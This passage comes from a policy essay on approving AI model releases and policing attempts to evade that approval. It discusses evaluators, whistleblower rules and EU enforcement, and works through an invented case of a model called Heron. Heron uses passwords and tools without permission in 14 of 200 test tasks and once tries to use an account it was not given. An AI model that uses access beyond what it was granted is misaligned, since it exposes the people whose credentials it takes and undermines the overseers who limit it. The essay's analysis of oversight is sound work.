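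Conditional approval lets reviewers approve part of a plan, or approve it with safeguards. They could let a company test with two people in each car, or run a model for a small team. The applicant gets some of what it wants and stays under supervision. In the United Texas case, the OCC's conditions were legally enforceable, and the approval would lapse if the bank did not convert within six months. The danger is that reviewers will use conditions to avoid refusing. They can guard against this by asking for the most important safeguards before the activity starts. The OCC asked for the agreements for foreign client banks before the conversion, but left the other fixes until afterwards.

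### Detecting and penalising evasion

Even a good approval process needs a way to identify those who bypass it. Neither the FCC nor the joint Microsoft-OpenAI board had one that worked in time.

Evasion often begins with a claim that no approval is needed. The person who controls the next step can check that claim with whoever supposedly granted the exemption, as Murati did when she asked OpenAI's lawyer. Organisations can make this a rule by accepting an exemption only in writing, directly from the person with authority to grant it. Section 612 takes a similar precaution by requiring a bank that applies to change its charter to send copies of the application to both its current and its prospective federal regulator, so that neither has to rely on the other, or on the bank, to find out about it.

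Staff are usually the first to know about an evasion. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. On a plain reading, the protection would not cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR. This gap is significant because two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to their dealings with outside evaluators.

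Two promises made in September 2026 were meant to bring more outside scrutiny to AI companies. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

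Neither promise appears to give an outsider the power to refuse anything. An embedded evaluator works under a contract with the company, which decides what the evaluator may see, whom they may tell and how long the arrangement lasts. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts on 9 October. An auditor under the accord has no statute to rely on if an executive withholds a document. In practice, both can examine what the company lets them see, report their findings to its managers or directors, and resign if they are ignored.

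Outside evaluators' access may be valuable even when the company can withdraw it. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, and they found serious weaknesses in its monitoring. A company that has publicly promised access would also find it embarrassing to withdraw it. The most useful term in a contract between a company and an evaluator would be a right to publish without the company's consent, including the fact that the company had overruled the evaluator. A right to see internal access records would be almost as useful, because without them nobody can tell whether staff are still using a model that a release board has refused.

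The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the Digital Omnibus, it supervises most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model. It may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to preserve documents. It can appoint independent auditors, so they don't depend on the company for their next contract. If it finds a breach, it can restrict the system or withdraw it from the market. But its inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers train their models in the United States.

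The fines differ even more. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, only slightly more than Swarm, a small start-up, agreed to pay. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs an inspection or ignores an order. For a company with sales of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €5 million for each day of delay. Turnover is only a rough measure of what a company gains from a breach, but a daily penalty keeps growing as long as the gain does.

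### An invented case

Calder, an imaginary AI company, has built a model called Heron. In 200 long test tasks, Heron used a password or tool without permission in 14, a rate of 7%. The company's release board refuses to approve it. In a letter, the board explains why and says it would change its decision if Heron completed 600 new tasks without a single failure. The board could then be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 0.5%. The refusal covers any use of Heron outside a repair team, under any name and in any country.

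Calder's head of sales suggests letting a partner, a cloud company with its own safety review, offer Heron to its customers. The partner's reviewers normally test for hacking and offensive content, so they would probably have missed the problem. But the two companies' contract requires any refusal to be passed on to the model's next reviewers, as the rules for ships and banks do. Calder's board sends its letter and the test results within two days. The partner's reviewers then have to write down how they have dealt with the 14 failures, and they turn Heron down because they can't.

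Someone else proposes a launch in a country that has no AI law. Officials there would not learn of the refusal through any register or treaty, and nobody in the government is responsible for reading it. The board's decision stops the launch only because it covers release anywhere. If Calder had written its rules to match each country's law, Heron would have gone on sale there.

The product team then plans a "research preview" for 50,000 people on a waiting list. Calder's rules go by whether people outside the company can give the model tasks, so the name makes no difference. A manager tells the engineer who controls the servers that the legal department has cleared the preview. The engineer checks with the legal department and learns that it has not heard of the preview.

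Calder's programmers also want Heron, because it writes code faster than anything else they have. The objection applies to them too, since a model that borrows passwords would borrow Calder's. The board gives a 12-person repair team conditional approval to use Heron for 60 days, on isolated computers with no live passwords, and refuses everyone else. A month later, an embedded evaluator compares the access records with the list of approved users and finds 40 active accounts, 28 more than the board allowed. She cannot close the extra accounts, but she can report them to the board, which can close them.

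A hospital under cyberattack asks for help, and Heron is much better than the released models at tracing intruders. Calder's security chief uses the urgent exception, which lasts 72 hours, covers only the hospital's machines, and requires an engineer to approve every command. The board reviews the decision the following week and finds that the emergency was real and that the engineer blocked Heron's one attempt to use an account it had not been given. When the sales team asks for the same exception because a competitor is about to launch, the security chief refuses, because the rules define an emergency as a danger to people.

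The only option left to Calder's chief executive is to rewrite the board's charter and approve Heron himself, and no company rule prevents him from doing so. SB 53 would require Calder to publish and explain the change to its safety framework within 30 days, but the public might learn of it only after Heron was on sale. To prevent the launch, someone outside Calder would need the legal power to refuse it.
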